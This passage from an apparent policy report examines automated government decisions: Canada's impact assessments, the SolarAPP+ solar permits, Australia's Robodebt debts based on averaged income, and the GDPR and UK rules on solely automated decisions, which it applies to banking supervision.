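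With these checks, IRCC's approach is much better than letting software refuse visas. It is also easier to defend than fully automatic approval, because an officer may still notice a mistake. The approach would be harder to defend for approving a medicine, where one mistake could injure thousands of people.

### Departments score their own systems

The department that wants to automate a decision also completes the impact assessment, and the senior official responsible for the program approves it. That official has reasons to prefer a low score, since at Level II software may decide alone and an assistant deputy minister can approve the system, while Level III requires a person to make every final decision and approval from the top of the department. Even an honest team may underestimate the risks of its own project. DLA Piper warned in 2023 that assessments could understate risks, especially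 those of complex AI, whose biases are hard to detect, and that departments would then adopt insufficient safeguards.

The government's main safeguard is peer review. According to the Government of Canada (2025), reviewers examine the assessment and the supporting documents as well as the software. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use. It must also consult its lawyers and be ready to provide evidence for its answers. The Treasury Board's secretariat oversees compliance.

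Peer review should catch some systems that belong at Level III but have been placed at Level II. It can't catch systems wrongly placed at Level I, because Level I systems need no review. Departments also select their own reviewers, and a review may concentrate on technical questions. For example, the National Research Council's review of the visa system mainly assessed how IRCC had built the model, not how officers made decisions.

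Publication only helps if departments complete the assessments. DLA Piper found only a handful in 2023, mostly for immigration, and concluded that the requirement was missing many systems in use. The government has since published an early version of a register of its AI systems, which draws on access-to-information requests and answers to parliament as well as the assessments. Journalists and researchers can use it to look for systems that have no published assessment.

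As a simple improvement, the secretariat could pick some Level I and Level II assessments at random each year and have an independent team score the same systems without seeing the department's answers. If the two scores usually put a system at the same level, the government could answer its critics better than it can now. If they often differed, it would know which questions to rewrite and which systems need a person to make the final decision.

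## Instant permits for home solar panels in the United States

In hundreds of American cities and counties, software issues building permits for home solar panels without an official reading the application, and an inspector checks the panels after installation. Canada's visa system, by contrast, still has an officer decide every application. The federal National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) developed the permit software, called SolarAPP+, with local governments, the solar industry and the bodies that write building codes. NREL launched it in July 2021, so it has several years of results, unlike the World Bank's proposal for bank officers.

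### From the installer's entries to the permit

An installer applying for an ordinary permit typically sends the building department an electrical diagram and a roof plan, and an official checks them. With SolarAPP+, the installer answers standard questions about the equipment, the site and the installation method. According to SolarAPP+'s *How is compliance checked by the portal during the permitting process?*, the software looks up the equipment in the California Energy Commission's lists, does the calculations the codes require and automatically rejects incomplete or inconsistent entries.

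One calculation protects the busbar, the metal strip that distributes current inside a home's electrical panel. SolarAPP+'s *Technical FAQ* calls it the 120% rule. The software adds 125% of the solar equipment's output current to the main breaker's rating, and the total may not exceed 120% of the busbar's rating. An official doing the calculation by hand would get the same answer. If the busbar and the main breaker are both rated at 200 amps, the limit is 240 amps. A 6-kilowatt system at 240 volts produces 25 amps, which brings the total to about 231 amps, so the design passes. A 9-kilowatt system produces 37.5 amps, and its total of about 247 amps is over the limit.

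If a design fails, SolarAPP+ shows the installer which points to correct. Here the installer might choose a smaller system, or a smaller main breaker if the household's electricity demand allows it.

Many projects don't qualify for an instant permit. SolarAPP+'s *SolarAPP PV Eligibility* (2025) restricts the software to rooftop systems on existing houses and townhouses of up to three storeys. The equipment may weigh no more than four pounds per square foot, the roof can't have wooden shingles, and the building can't need structural changes. Panels on the ground, on blocks of flats or on commercial buildings go through the local authority's ordinary process. This is exception routing, which sends unusual projects to an official instead of refusing them.

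The software can't look everything up, so the installer has to attest that the building had a permit, that the equipment's fire rating matches the roof's and that the mountings meet the wind standard. The installer also supplies the total area of the roof, which helps determine how much of it must stay clear for firefighters. If any of this information is false, the software will issue a permit for a design that breaks the code, even though its calculations are correct.

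### What the inspector has to catch

The authority's staff inspect the finished installation before anyone switches it on, according to the International Code Council's *Contribute to the SolarAPP and help streamline residential solar permitting processes*. SolarAPP+ generates a checklist for each site, and the inspector compares it with the equipment on the house, starting at the electrical connection and working up to the roof. The installation can fail if a wire is thinner than the approved minimum.

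Some of the inspector's work needs judgement. One item on the checklist is whether the roof "appears to be structurally sound", and SolarAPP+'s *How do inspections work if no plan set is submitted?* tells inspectors to use their best judgement on whether the installer did a professional job. Inspectors must also confirm that firefighters can get across the roof, without the site plan they would have for an ordinary permit.

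The permit is fully automated, but an official still has to inspect and approve the finished system. NREL and its partners automated the calculations and left officials the questions they can answer only by looking at the house. That division is sensible, but it makes the inspection more important than it was when an official had already studied the plans.

### How much time the software saves

NREL's *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)* (Cook, Akar and colleagues, 2024) counted 18,906 projects that 668 installers submitted through SolarAPP+ in 2023. Participating authorities processed about 43% of their solar permits this way. For panels without a battery, the median ordinary permit took seven business days, while the median SolarAPP+ permit took none. About 13% of ordinary permits took more than 30 business days, compared with fewer than 1% of SolarAPP+ permits.

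The median time from application to passed inspection was 33 business days with SolarAPP+ and 47.5 without it. Review of a single submission accounts for at most seven days of that 14.5-day gap. Part of the rest may come from applications that officials sent back for revision. Installers who use SolarAPP+ may also work faster, in which case the software didn't cause the whole gap.

Cook and colleagues estimate that the software saved officials about 15,400 hours in 2023, assuming that officials would otherwise have spent 42.5 minutes on every permit and revision, the midpoint of the 25 to 60 minutes that authorities had reported. The estimate does not subtract the time officials spent introducing the software. The saving averages about 100 hours for each of the 150 authorities where installers used the software, or two and a half weeks of one person's work. Large cities saved much more. For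 most authorities, the shorter wait for homeowners is probably the greater benefit.

Use of SolarAPP+ roughly doubled in 2024. Installers submitted 37,393 permits through it that year, and a typical SolarAPP+ project passed inspection 12 business days sooner than one permitted the ordinary way, according to *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (2026). The results are hard to compare with those for 2023 because about 73% of the 2024 permits included a battery, up from 26% the year before.

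### Do more installations fail inspection?

Faster permits would not be worthwhile if they made installations more dangerous. Cook and colleagues obtained complete inspection records from 11 authorities for solar panels installed without batteries. In 2023, 35% of SolarAPP+ projects failed at least one inspection, compared with 29% of ordinary projects. Excluding Phoenix, the largest user of SolarAPP+, the rates were 23% for SolarAPP+ projects and 26% for ordinary ones.

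Phoenix may belong in the comparison, because any problems the software causes could well show up first in the city that uses it most. But SolarAPP+ projects failed no more often than ordinary ones in seven of the 11 places, which would be surprising if the software regularly approved bad designs. Earlier reviews had also found similar pass rates for both kinds of permit. The software probably has no large effect on failures in most places, but somebody should find out what happened in Phoenix.

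The reasons for failure are more reassuring than the failure rates. Of the failed SolarAPP+ inspections with a known cause, 78% involved the quality of the work, such as equipment that was not installed to code. An official's review of the plans would not have prevented these failures. In another 17%, the installation did not match the approved design or the checklist was not at the site. These are problems with how installers used SolarAPP+, for which Cook and colleagues suggest more training.

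### Easier projects and better installers

Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not control for differences between the two groups. Eligible projects are simpler by design, because houses with weak roofs or unusual electrical connections have to use the ordinary route. Installers also choose whether to use the software, and well-organised firms may have adopted it sooner. Both differences would make SolarAPP+ look better than it is. The results also come from the laboratory that developed the software. It asked 47 authorities for records, and 32 could supply usable data.

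Independent evidence is scarcer. Cook and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate by Plaisted that the software cuts permitting costs by $0.20 to $0.57 per watt, or $1,200 to $3,420 for a 6-kilowatt system. Cook and colleagues' own estimate is somewhat lower and assumes that costs fall by the same percentage as waiting times. Neither estimate covers safety.

A better study would follow the same installers before and after a city adopts the software and count only projects that would have been eligible in both periods. California required cities with more than 50,000 people to offer instant permits by the end of September 2023 and gave most smaller ones another year. A researcher could also compare inspection failures during that year in cities just above and just below 50,000 people. Well-organised installers work in both groups of cities, so their choice of permit would affect the results much less.

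### California makes instant permits compulsory

California's legislature removed most of the discretion from solar permits before it required automation. Under a 2014 law, local governments must approve every complete application for a small rooftop system that meets a published checklist, and they can consider only health and safety. *SB 379*, which passed in 2022, required them to run an online platform, such as SolarAPP+, that checks compliance and issues permits in real time. *Solar App Webinar Questions* (2023), a set of answers for local officials, explains that both the review and the issue of the permit must be automatic. A city therefore can't comply by having an official sign off on the software's result. German law would likewise require the legislature to remove the discretion before automation.

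Of the 97 authorities that had fully adopted SolarAPP+ by the end of 2023, more than 70 did so in the last months of that year, largely because of the deadline in California's mandate. By the end of 2024, 215 had adopted it fully.

The benefit to applicants is less clear. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *Residential solar energy systems* (2022) cites NREL data showing that the median permit in California already took only four days, although some took weeks or months longer. The bill's author said that delays led 10% of applicants to withdraw and that applications in San Jose rose by more than 600% after the city automated its permits using its own software. The San Jose figure is weak evidence that automation helped, because solar panels also became much cheaper over the same period.

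### What building officials objected to

The strongest opposition came from California Building Officials (CALBO), an association whose members enforce building codes. In a letter about an earlier version of the bill, CALBO (2021) wrote that SolarAPP+ still needed testing and that nobody had confirmed it could fully detect safety hazards. CALBO also objected to applying one rule to places with different geography and resources, and noted that only 71% of local governments had complied with the 2014 law. It preferred enforcing that law first and letting cities try the software voluntarily.

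The objection about testing was reasonable in April 2021, before the public launch. It is weaker now, after tens of thousands of permits, although inspection failures measure safety imperfectly because they leave out the hazards that inspectors miss. The demand that software detect every hazard was always too strict, because officials who review plans miss some too, and most of the known failures came from work that began after the permit was issued.

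Each authority can enter its own wind speeds, snow loads and temperatures for the software to use in its calculations. But the software can't handle every local rule, and conflicts with local codes are among the most common reasons authorities give for delay.

When SB 379 came before the Senate, CALBO asked for exemptions for small cities and for designs that SolarAPP+ can't handle, and for a two-year trial before any mandate. The bill's author agreed to the exemptions, but the legislature passed the bill without waiting for a trial. This was risky because fewer than ten Californian cities had adopted or were adopting such a platform in January 2022. After the law passed, CALBO's *Automated Permitting for Solar Energy Systems* (2022) described the software as a "safe and standardized" way to review plans and asked members to report any safety concerns. CALBO may have become more confident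 in SolarAPP+, or it may simply have been making the best of a law its members now had to follow.

### When a later inspection can replace an earlier review

Four features make it reasonable to issue these permits without an official. Most design questions under the code can be settled by arithmetic. The designs are standard and use equipment from approved lists. A licensed contractor is responsible for the entries and, under the terms of SolarAPP+, is liable if the installation breaks the code, as with ordinary permits. Finally, someone inspects the system before it is switched on.

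The inspection is the most important safeguard because it limits the harm from mistakes by the software and the installer. Liability is a weaker protection, since a bankrupt installer can't pay for a burnt roof. After a wrongful approval, the installer usually has to make a second visit, and Cook and colleagues put the cost at around $200. Some mistakes are more expensive, such as when the inspector finds that the panels are on an extension that never had a permit, and the project stops until somebody resolves the problem. An official with the property's records might have noticed this before the work began.

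A later inspection can replace an official's review only if it happens before a defect causes harm, the inspector can see the defect, and the builder can still fix it. It would not work for foundations under a finished house. The authority also needs enough inspectors, because a rushed visit to a system that no official has reviewed is a much weaker check than a review followed by a visit.

California may change inspections too. By September 2026, its legislature had advanced a bill that would let residents request remote inspections of home solar and battery systems (Casey, 2026, *California advances bill enabling remote inspections of residential solar and storage systems*). This could save residents another long wait, and photographs can already spare some inspectors a climb onto the roof. However, an installer who takes the photographs can leave out a loose cable. A live video call in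 which the inspector directs the camera would be safer, especially if the authority still visited a random sample of homes and compared the results.

### What a banker's transfer has in common with a solar panel

Approving a branch director's transfer is like issuing an instant solar permit in some ways. The bank can answer standard questions, the supervisor can punish it for false answers, and software can send unusual cases to an official. The director's existing approval also resembles a panel's place on the list of approved equipment. But a listed panel works in much the same way on every roof, while a director's conflicts of interest depend on the branch. There is also no formula for assessing a director's experience, as there is for calculating a solar system's electrical current.

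The most important difference is that solar panels are inspected before the power goes on, while Marta, the director, can approve loans on her first morning without a similar check. A bad loan may look good for two years. A supervisor could imitate the solar inspection by letting her start at once but requiring head office to approve her larger loans until an official has checked her local ties. That would catch the loan to her brother's building firm if the official looked for it. It would not show whether she lends carefully, because finding that out takes longer than any bank would wait.

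## Australia's Robodebt: debts calculated from averaged income

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used an automated system to find people who had supposedly received too much in welfare benefits and to demand the money back. It calculated many of these debts by assuming that people had earned the same amount in every fortnight of a period, even if they had worked for only part of it. The government later admitted that it had no legal basis for such debts. Robodebt lacked two protections found in automated solar permitting, where the software grants what the applicant wants and an inspector can catch a mistake before the power goes on.

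### From a yearly total to a debt

Many Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their income every two weeks to Centrelink, through which the Department of Human Services paid benefits. Employers report wages to the tax office, but may give only a total for the financial year (July to June).

Suppose Daniel packs fruit from July to December and earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$26,000. He claims no benefit while he works. From January to June he has no work, so he claims a benefit for those 13 fortnights and correctly reports zero income. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$200 in that fortnight.

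Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a Federal Court judgment, describes how the system worked. It would have treated Daniel roughly as follows:

1. The software finds that the tax office has a record of A$26,000 in wages, while Daniel reported none to Centrelink.
2. It sends him a letter telling him to confirm or update his income by a certain date.
3. If he doesn't explain the difference, the software spreads the A$26,000 evenly over the year, which gives A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights.
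4. Someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$200 in benefit. Daniel received A$600, so the software concludes that he was overpaid by A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights when he had no work.
5. It sends him a demand for A$5,200, to which the agency could add a 10% penalty.

Daniel owes nothing. The tax office has the right total, and he reported his income truthfully. If his employer had given the dates he worked, the software would have spread his wages over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. Averaging also works for somebody who earns the same amount all year, but it fails for people with casual or seasonal jobs, who are common among those who need benefits. The comparison depended on the assumption that a yearly total could show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, a judgement hidden in what looked like a purely factual check of two records.

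Replying did not necessarily help. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that some people logged on and confirmed their yearly income total because it was correct. Nobody had warned them that the software would then average the total and use it to claim a debt, according to extracts from the commission's report in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023).

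### The checks that officials stopped making

For years before Robodebt, the agency had compared its records with the tax office's, but a discrepancy only led an official to open the file. Officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more specific pay information.

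Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. These would have taken 43 years to process at the old pace, so the agency planned to handle most cases online, with as little staff involvement as possible. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters and told staff to direct people to the website. The royal commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

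Recipients now had to do the work that officials had done before. Some had to prove what they had earned in particular fortnights five years earlier, although the agency's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. Other recipients never saw the letter because the agency had sent it to an old address or an online account they no longer used.

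The agency had good reason to expect that many people would not respond, since only about 40% had made contact in pilots in 2015. By late January 2017, the online system had averaged the income of 99,404 people to claim debts from them, 76% of everyone it had dealt with. Robodebt used people's failure to respond as evidence against them, unlike German deemed approval, which lets an applicant benefit when an authority does not respond.

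Removing officials saved less than the government had hoped. The online system worked so badly that the agency had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries. The royal commission also found that the government had overestimated the number of debts and their average size.

### How many debts were wrong

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to Murphy. That is roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, using methods that included deducting money from their benefits, taking their tax refunds and hiring debt collectors.

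These figures count debts that had no proper legal basis, so they don't show how often the software reached the wrong amount. When the agency recalculated certain debts from payslips and bank statements, it found that some people had been overpaid by at least as much as it had collected from them. Others, like Daniel, owed nothing. A government should not collect a debt that it can't prove just because some of the people it pursues might owe money.

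### Why the debts were unlawful

The law based these benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, so that people received help when they needed it. The court declared in 2021 that a debt was invalid if the government relied only on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a steady income. An official could still use averaging for someone whose payslips showed the same wage every fortnight.

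The problem was therefore the evidence rather than the use of a computer. An official who calculated Daniel's debt by hand from the same averaged income would have had no better proof that he owed it. OPC advises that a system needs express legal authority to make a decision under Australian federal legislation, but such authority would not have made Robodebt lawful.

The 10% penalty required evidence that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income, but the government seems to have assumed they had whenever averaging produced a debt. Daniel had reported everything correctly, so he would have paid a penalty for something he had not done.

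### Warnings that the government did not act on

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told the responsible ministers that the plan would need new legislation. A few weeks later, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said that no legislation was necessary. Cabinet approved the proposal, which also claimed falsely that the way the government assessed income would not change.

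The software began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, and by Christmas the media were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. Some had first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Ministers kept the scheme running, defended it and attacked its critics in the media. The policy department obtained new in-house advice that supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law or court decision. It gave this advice to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. When the Ombudsman also obtained the 2014 advice, the department falsely claimed that a change to the process had resolved the earlier concerns. The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited it for years.

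The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, had reached the opposite conclusion. By the end of May 2017, it had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 cases, according to Murphy. The agency corrected those people's debts but did not appeal or change the system. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions. But when software applies a fixed rule, a ruling that the rule is wrong casts doubt on every case decided with it.

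An outside law firm advised in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but the government left the advice in draft and did not act on it. When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, government lawyers told the agency that averaging could not establish the debt. The agency recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. Correcting individual errors is normally a sign that review is working, but here it had become a way to keep the scheme running.

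The government's most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, confirmed in September 2019 that averaging alone was not enough to establish a debt. In November, the government stopped using it as the sole basis for debts and accepted a court declaration that a debt in another case, Amato, was invalid.

### Refunds and compensation

In May 2020, the government announced that it would refund the money it had collected on debts based on averaging and cancel what was still owed on them. A class action then led to a A$112 million settlement, which Murphy approved in 2021. At that point, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "massive" blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

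The royal commission later published thousands of documents, which led to a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026, a judge approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). No court tried the new claim, but the judge considered it stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems were well known.

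People who repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without providing further evidence, unless a recalculation showed that they owed at least as much as they had paid. People excluded by that recalculation and people who never paid can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may result in a much larger payment but requires evidence and takes longer. The administrators expect to pay the last of these claims by the end of July 2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

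The two settlements could cost A$660.5 million, on top of the refunds. Some of the harm was irreversible. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with Robodebt demands. The new settlement lets people who were close to the deceased claim for a resulting psychiatric illness.

### Which change would have protected Daniel?

Robodebt combined a false assumption about income, no legal basis, a reversed burden of proof, an adverse outcome and enormous scale. Changing one of these causes at a time in Daniel's case makes them easier to separate.

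| Single change | Result for Daniel |
|---|---|
| The software uses his actual pay for each fortnight | No debt |
| Parliament makes averaging lawful | The same false debt, which he now has to pay |
| The agency must prove an overpayment before claiming it | No debt, because the pay records show when he worked |
| The software can send a query but can't claim a debt | A worrying letter, after which the outcome depends on how an official investigates |
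| The agency reviews 20,000 people a year instead of sending 20,000 letters a week | Probably no letter, but the same false debt if the software selects him |

Using the right facts or putting the burden of proof on the agency would have protected Daniel. The legal problem mattered because it gave people a way to get their money back, but legalising the formula would not have made the scheme more accurate.

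The burden of proof is probably the more important of the two, because no designer can foresee every false assumption. A bad formula wastes officials' time if the agency has to obtain evidence of actual fortnightly income before claiming money, but if the citizen has to disprove the debt, the agency takes money from people who have lost their payslips, moved house or don't understand the letter.

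The scheme's scale increased the number of victims and probably also made the typical demand less justified. Officials had already reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files for each year, and the royal commission thought these probably contained most of the overpaid money. When the government went back to the remaining files, it pursued hundreds of thousands of people whose discrepancies were smaller or easier to explain.

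### Approving the same formula by hand

Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summarised the royal commission's basic message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That is right if the human investigates the case, since an official who only approved the software's calculation would have made little difference.

Suppose an official sees Daniel's annual income of A$26,000, the average of A$1,000 a fortnight, a note that he has not replied and a proposed debt of A$5,200. The arithmetic is correct and the official has been instructed to use averaging when there is no reply, so the official approves the debt. A careful official might wonder why Daniel reported no income from January to June, but could help him only if the rules allowed officials to stop the case and ask the employer for pay records.

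The agency ran a manual version in 2015, before the online system. Staff handled the cases, but if the recipient did not respond, they still relied on the tax data to claim a debt, so the flaw existed before automation. Automation let the government repeat it far more often and made it harder for recipients to reach anyone who might listen.

Superficial approval is tempting because it needs far fewer staff. If an agency has 15,000 proposed debts a week and an official spends five minutes on each, about 33 full-time staff can approve them all. If a proper investigation takes three hours, the agency needs about 1,200. These times are illustrative, but an agency under pressure to save money could easily choose the five-minute check and still say that a person had approved every debt.

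The government would have done better to use the software to decide which cases to drop. If an employer's dates explained a discrepancy, as they would have for Daniel, the software could have closed the case without sending a letter. Officials could then have investigated the largest remaining discrepancies and requested pay records. This would have recovered less than the government had promised, but much of the promised money did not exist.

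### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's MiDAS system automated findings of fraud, an even more serious accusation than Robodebt's, and was wrong in 93% of the cases that the state's auditor reviewed. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which a mismatch between two records cannot establish, just as averaging could not show that Daniel had failed to report his income.

Michigan's error rate was so high that a small audit would have revealed it. If officials had properly investigated 200 randomly chosen findings in the first month, they could have expected about 186 to be wrong. A similar audit would have exposed Robodebt only if the auditors had obtained people's pay records, because repeating the software's calculation would have produced the same result every time.

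### Australia's unfinished law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated services and a body to audit them. It said agencies that automate decisions should offer a clear route to review, explain the process in plain language and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Publishing the rules might have been especially useful for Robodebt because an expert in benefits law would quickly have seen the problem with dividing a year's wages by 26.

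The government accepted the recommendations on the framework and the audit body in November 2023 (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2023). It held consultations in 2024 and early 2025, but progress has been slow. In July 2026, it put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). In September, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill, which would require risk assessments and explanations and generally prohibit automating discretionary judgements (OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government was unlikely to support the bill and said it was still consulting on its own framework, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

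Australian agencies are still automating decisions. Since November 2025, a mandatory tool has determined how much support older people qualify for in aged care. A human assessor collects and enters the information in every case but can't override the result, even when they can see that it is wrong. The health department received 834 requests for internal review, and some people whose health had worsened were placed in a lower category. The Senate passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgement.

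The government's 2026 disability insurance bill went further by letting computers exercise discretion and make "evaluative" judgements, iTnews reported. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that people would find it harder to get such decisions reviewed. Parliament has since passed new disability insurance laws, according to the scheme's website (NDIS, 2026).

Automated welfare penalties are also returning. The employment department suspended some of the most severe ones for more than two years because of IT errors and failures to implement social security policy correctly. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the department confirmed they would resume the following week, with IT changes and better staff training. Welfare advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.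 They have a good case for seeing the test results before the penalties resume, since the people harmed by another error would be those least able to wait for a refund.

Outsiders often can't tell where agencies use automation. In January 2026, the information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and none published guidelines or policies on how they use the technology.

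A new law could fix the lack of disclosure, but it would not necessarily have stopped Robodebt, which already broke the law. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the reforms so far protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper structural causes. One of the royal commission's less prominent recommendations addresses the failure of 2015 more directly. When officials circulate a budget proposal to other agencies and Cabinet ministers, they would have to attach any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation. Under that rule, the ministers deciding on Robodebt in 2015 would have received the warning about averaging before the software sent any letters.

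## Notice, reasons and appeal after an automated decision

Most people who received a Robodebt demand never reached a tribunal. EU and British law give people rights when software makes decisions about them without real human involvement. In the United States, taxpayers can cancel many automatic corrections to their returns by objecting within 60 days. The American corrections are the better guide to what happens in practice, because the tax authority issues millions of them and many recipients don't understand the letter.

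### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing someone a welfare benefit has a legal effect, while showing them a shoe advert usually has no significant effect.

An official's signature doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. According to guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, the human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, adds practical signs of such involvement from an Austrian court case, such as staff being trained in independent assessment, keeping records and discussing the results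 with the people affected.

Although the article speaks of a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, the EU's Court of Justice reads it as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains. It has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- The person has explicitly consented.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards.

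A public authority will usually need the third exception, authorisation by law. It rarely has a contract with the applicant, and somebody who needs a permit can't freely refuse consent. Austria's and Finland's general rules on automation can supply the authorisation, as can the specific provisions that Germany requires. The wording of Article 22 doesn't distinguish between favourable and adverse decisions, so a supervisor needs this authorisation even if its software only approves people.

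A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law. A person's rights against a public authority therefore depend heavily on the national legislature. This is why Finland can offer a free administrative review while Austria lets people object without giving reasons.

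### Two rulings about credit scores

The Court of Justice has made Article 22 harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the agency would owe the woman no explanation because it had not refused the loan, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

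Suppose a banking supervisor buys software that scores candidates for suitability, and officials refuse nearly everyone who scores below 40. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score probably counts as the decision, even though an official signs each refusal. The court set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. The rate at which officials agree with the score isn't enough to settle the question, because careful officials will often agree with an accurate score. Checking the files for evidence that officials considered anything else would be more informative.

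The second ruling, from February 2025, involved a mobile phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula isn't enough, because most people could not use it to check the result. It may be enough to explain how different data would have changed the outcome, for example that the customer would have passed with two late payments instead of four. If the company says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

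Fixed-rule software can meet this standard easily. If a supervisor's checklist allows a branch director to move only to a branch that is at most 50% larger, the supervisor can explain a refusal by saying that the new branch is 70% larger. A system that learns from data may combine hundreds of facts, and changing any one of them might not alter the result. An authority should not let such a system refuse applicants if it can't give them a useful explanation.

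In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the changes to the necessity test and the contract exception would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. A draft compromise between the member states appeared to drop the changes, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026). The existing text applies unless the European Parliament and the member states agree to amend it. Regulators would gain little from a wider contract exception because they seldom make decisions under a contract.

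### The British rule and token human involvement

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In January 2026, Shoosmiths expected the change to take effect early that year. The Act permits most fully automated decisions on any ordinary legal basis, including a public authority's tasks in the public interest. The old restrictions remain only for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Criminal records are not in that category, although they can matter far more than health to whether a banker is approved.

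In return, an organisation must tell people about the automated decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This approach suits simple favourable decisions, such as renewing a resident's parking permit, which hardly need special legislation. But it relies more on people using their rights after something has gone wrong.

These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Critics object that such a rule encourages organisations to avoid their duties by giving a person a token role. Shoosmiths say the old law created a similar incentive, because adding a person avoided the prohibition, and expect the new Act to remove it in the public sector. That seems too optimistic, since an organisation can still save work by avoiding the duties to inform people and review their cases.

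Suppose a council's software proposes 300 refusals a day, and an officer approves each one in 20 seconds, finishing them all in 100 minutes. The Act requires meaningful involvement, so the council would probably be breaking the law if it denied applicants the safeguards. But applicants see only a letter with an officer's name and have no reason to suspect that software wrote the refusal. Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, which could make the rule clearer or weaker.

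*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that human involvement is a primary safeguard in British law and policy, but that a growing body of research questions its reliability when reviewers lack training, time or information. It would be better to give people the same notice and review whenever software has largely shaped a decision, whoever signed it. Canada's directive comes closer to this because it also covers software that only assists officials. In the UK, people can at least object when an authority uses their data for a public-interest task, whether or not an official was involved. The authority must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

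### Which rules protect a banker or a bank

Data-protection law protects individuals, so it treats the World Bank's two examples differently. If software refuses to approve a branch director, the director loses a job opportunity, which is probably a significant effect even though the bank made the application. If software wrongly reports that a bank has not published its leverage ratio, the bank has no rights under Article 22 because it is a company.

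| Automated decision | Data-protection rule | On the AI Act's high-risk list? |
|---|---|---|
| National supervisor refuses a branch director | GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not |
| ECB refuses a board member | Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, Article 24 | Probably not |
| Supervisor flags a gap in a bank's disclosures | None for the bank | No |
| Bank's software rejects an employee for promotion | GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, under employment |

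The GDPR binds national supervisors but not the EU's own institutions. The ECB must follow a parallel law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, whose Article 24 restricts solely automated decisions in almost the same words. The main difference for the ECB is that EU law has to authorise the automation, so a national law that lets a country's own supervisor approve bankers automatically would not cover the ECB.

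The ECB must normally let a bank comment before it takes a supervisory decision against it, and it must give reasons for the decision. These duties help protect banks against an automated fine or public notice, but they don't clearly cover an internal flag that only raises a bank's risk rating. A supervisor should therefore tell banks about such flags even if no privacy law requires it.

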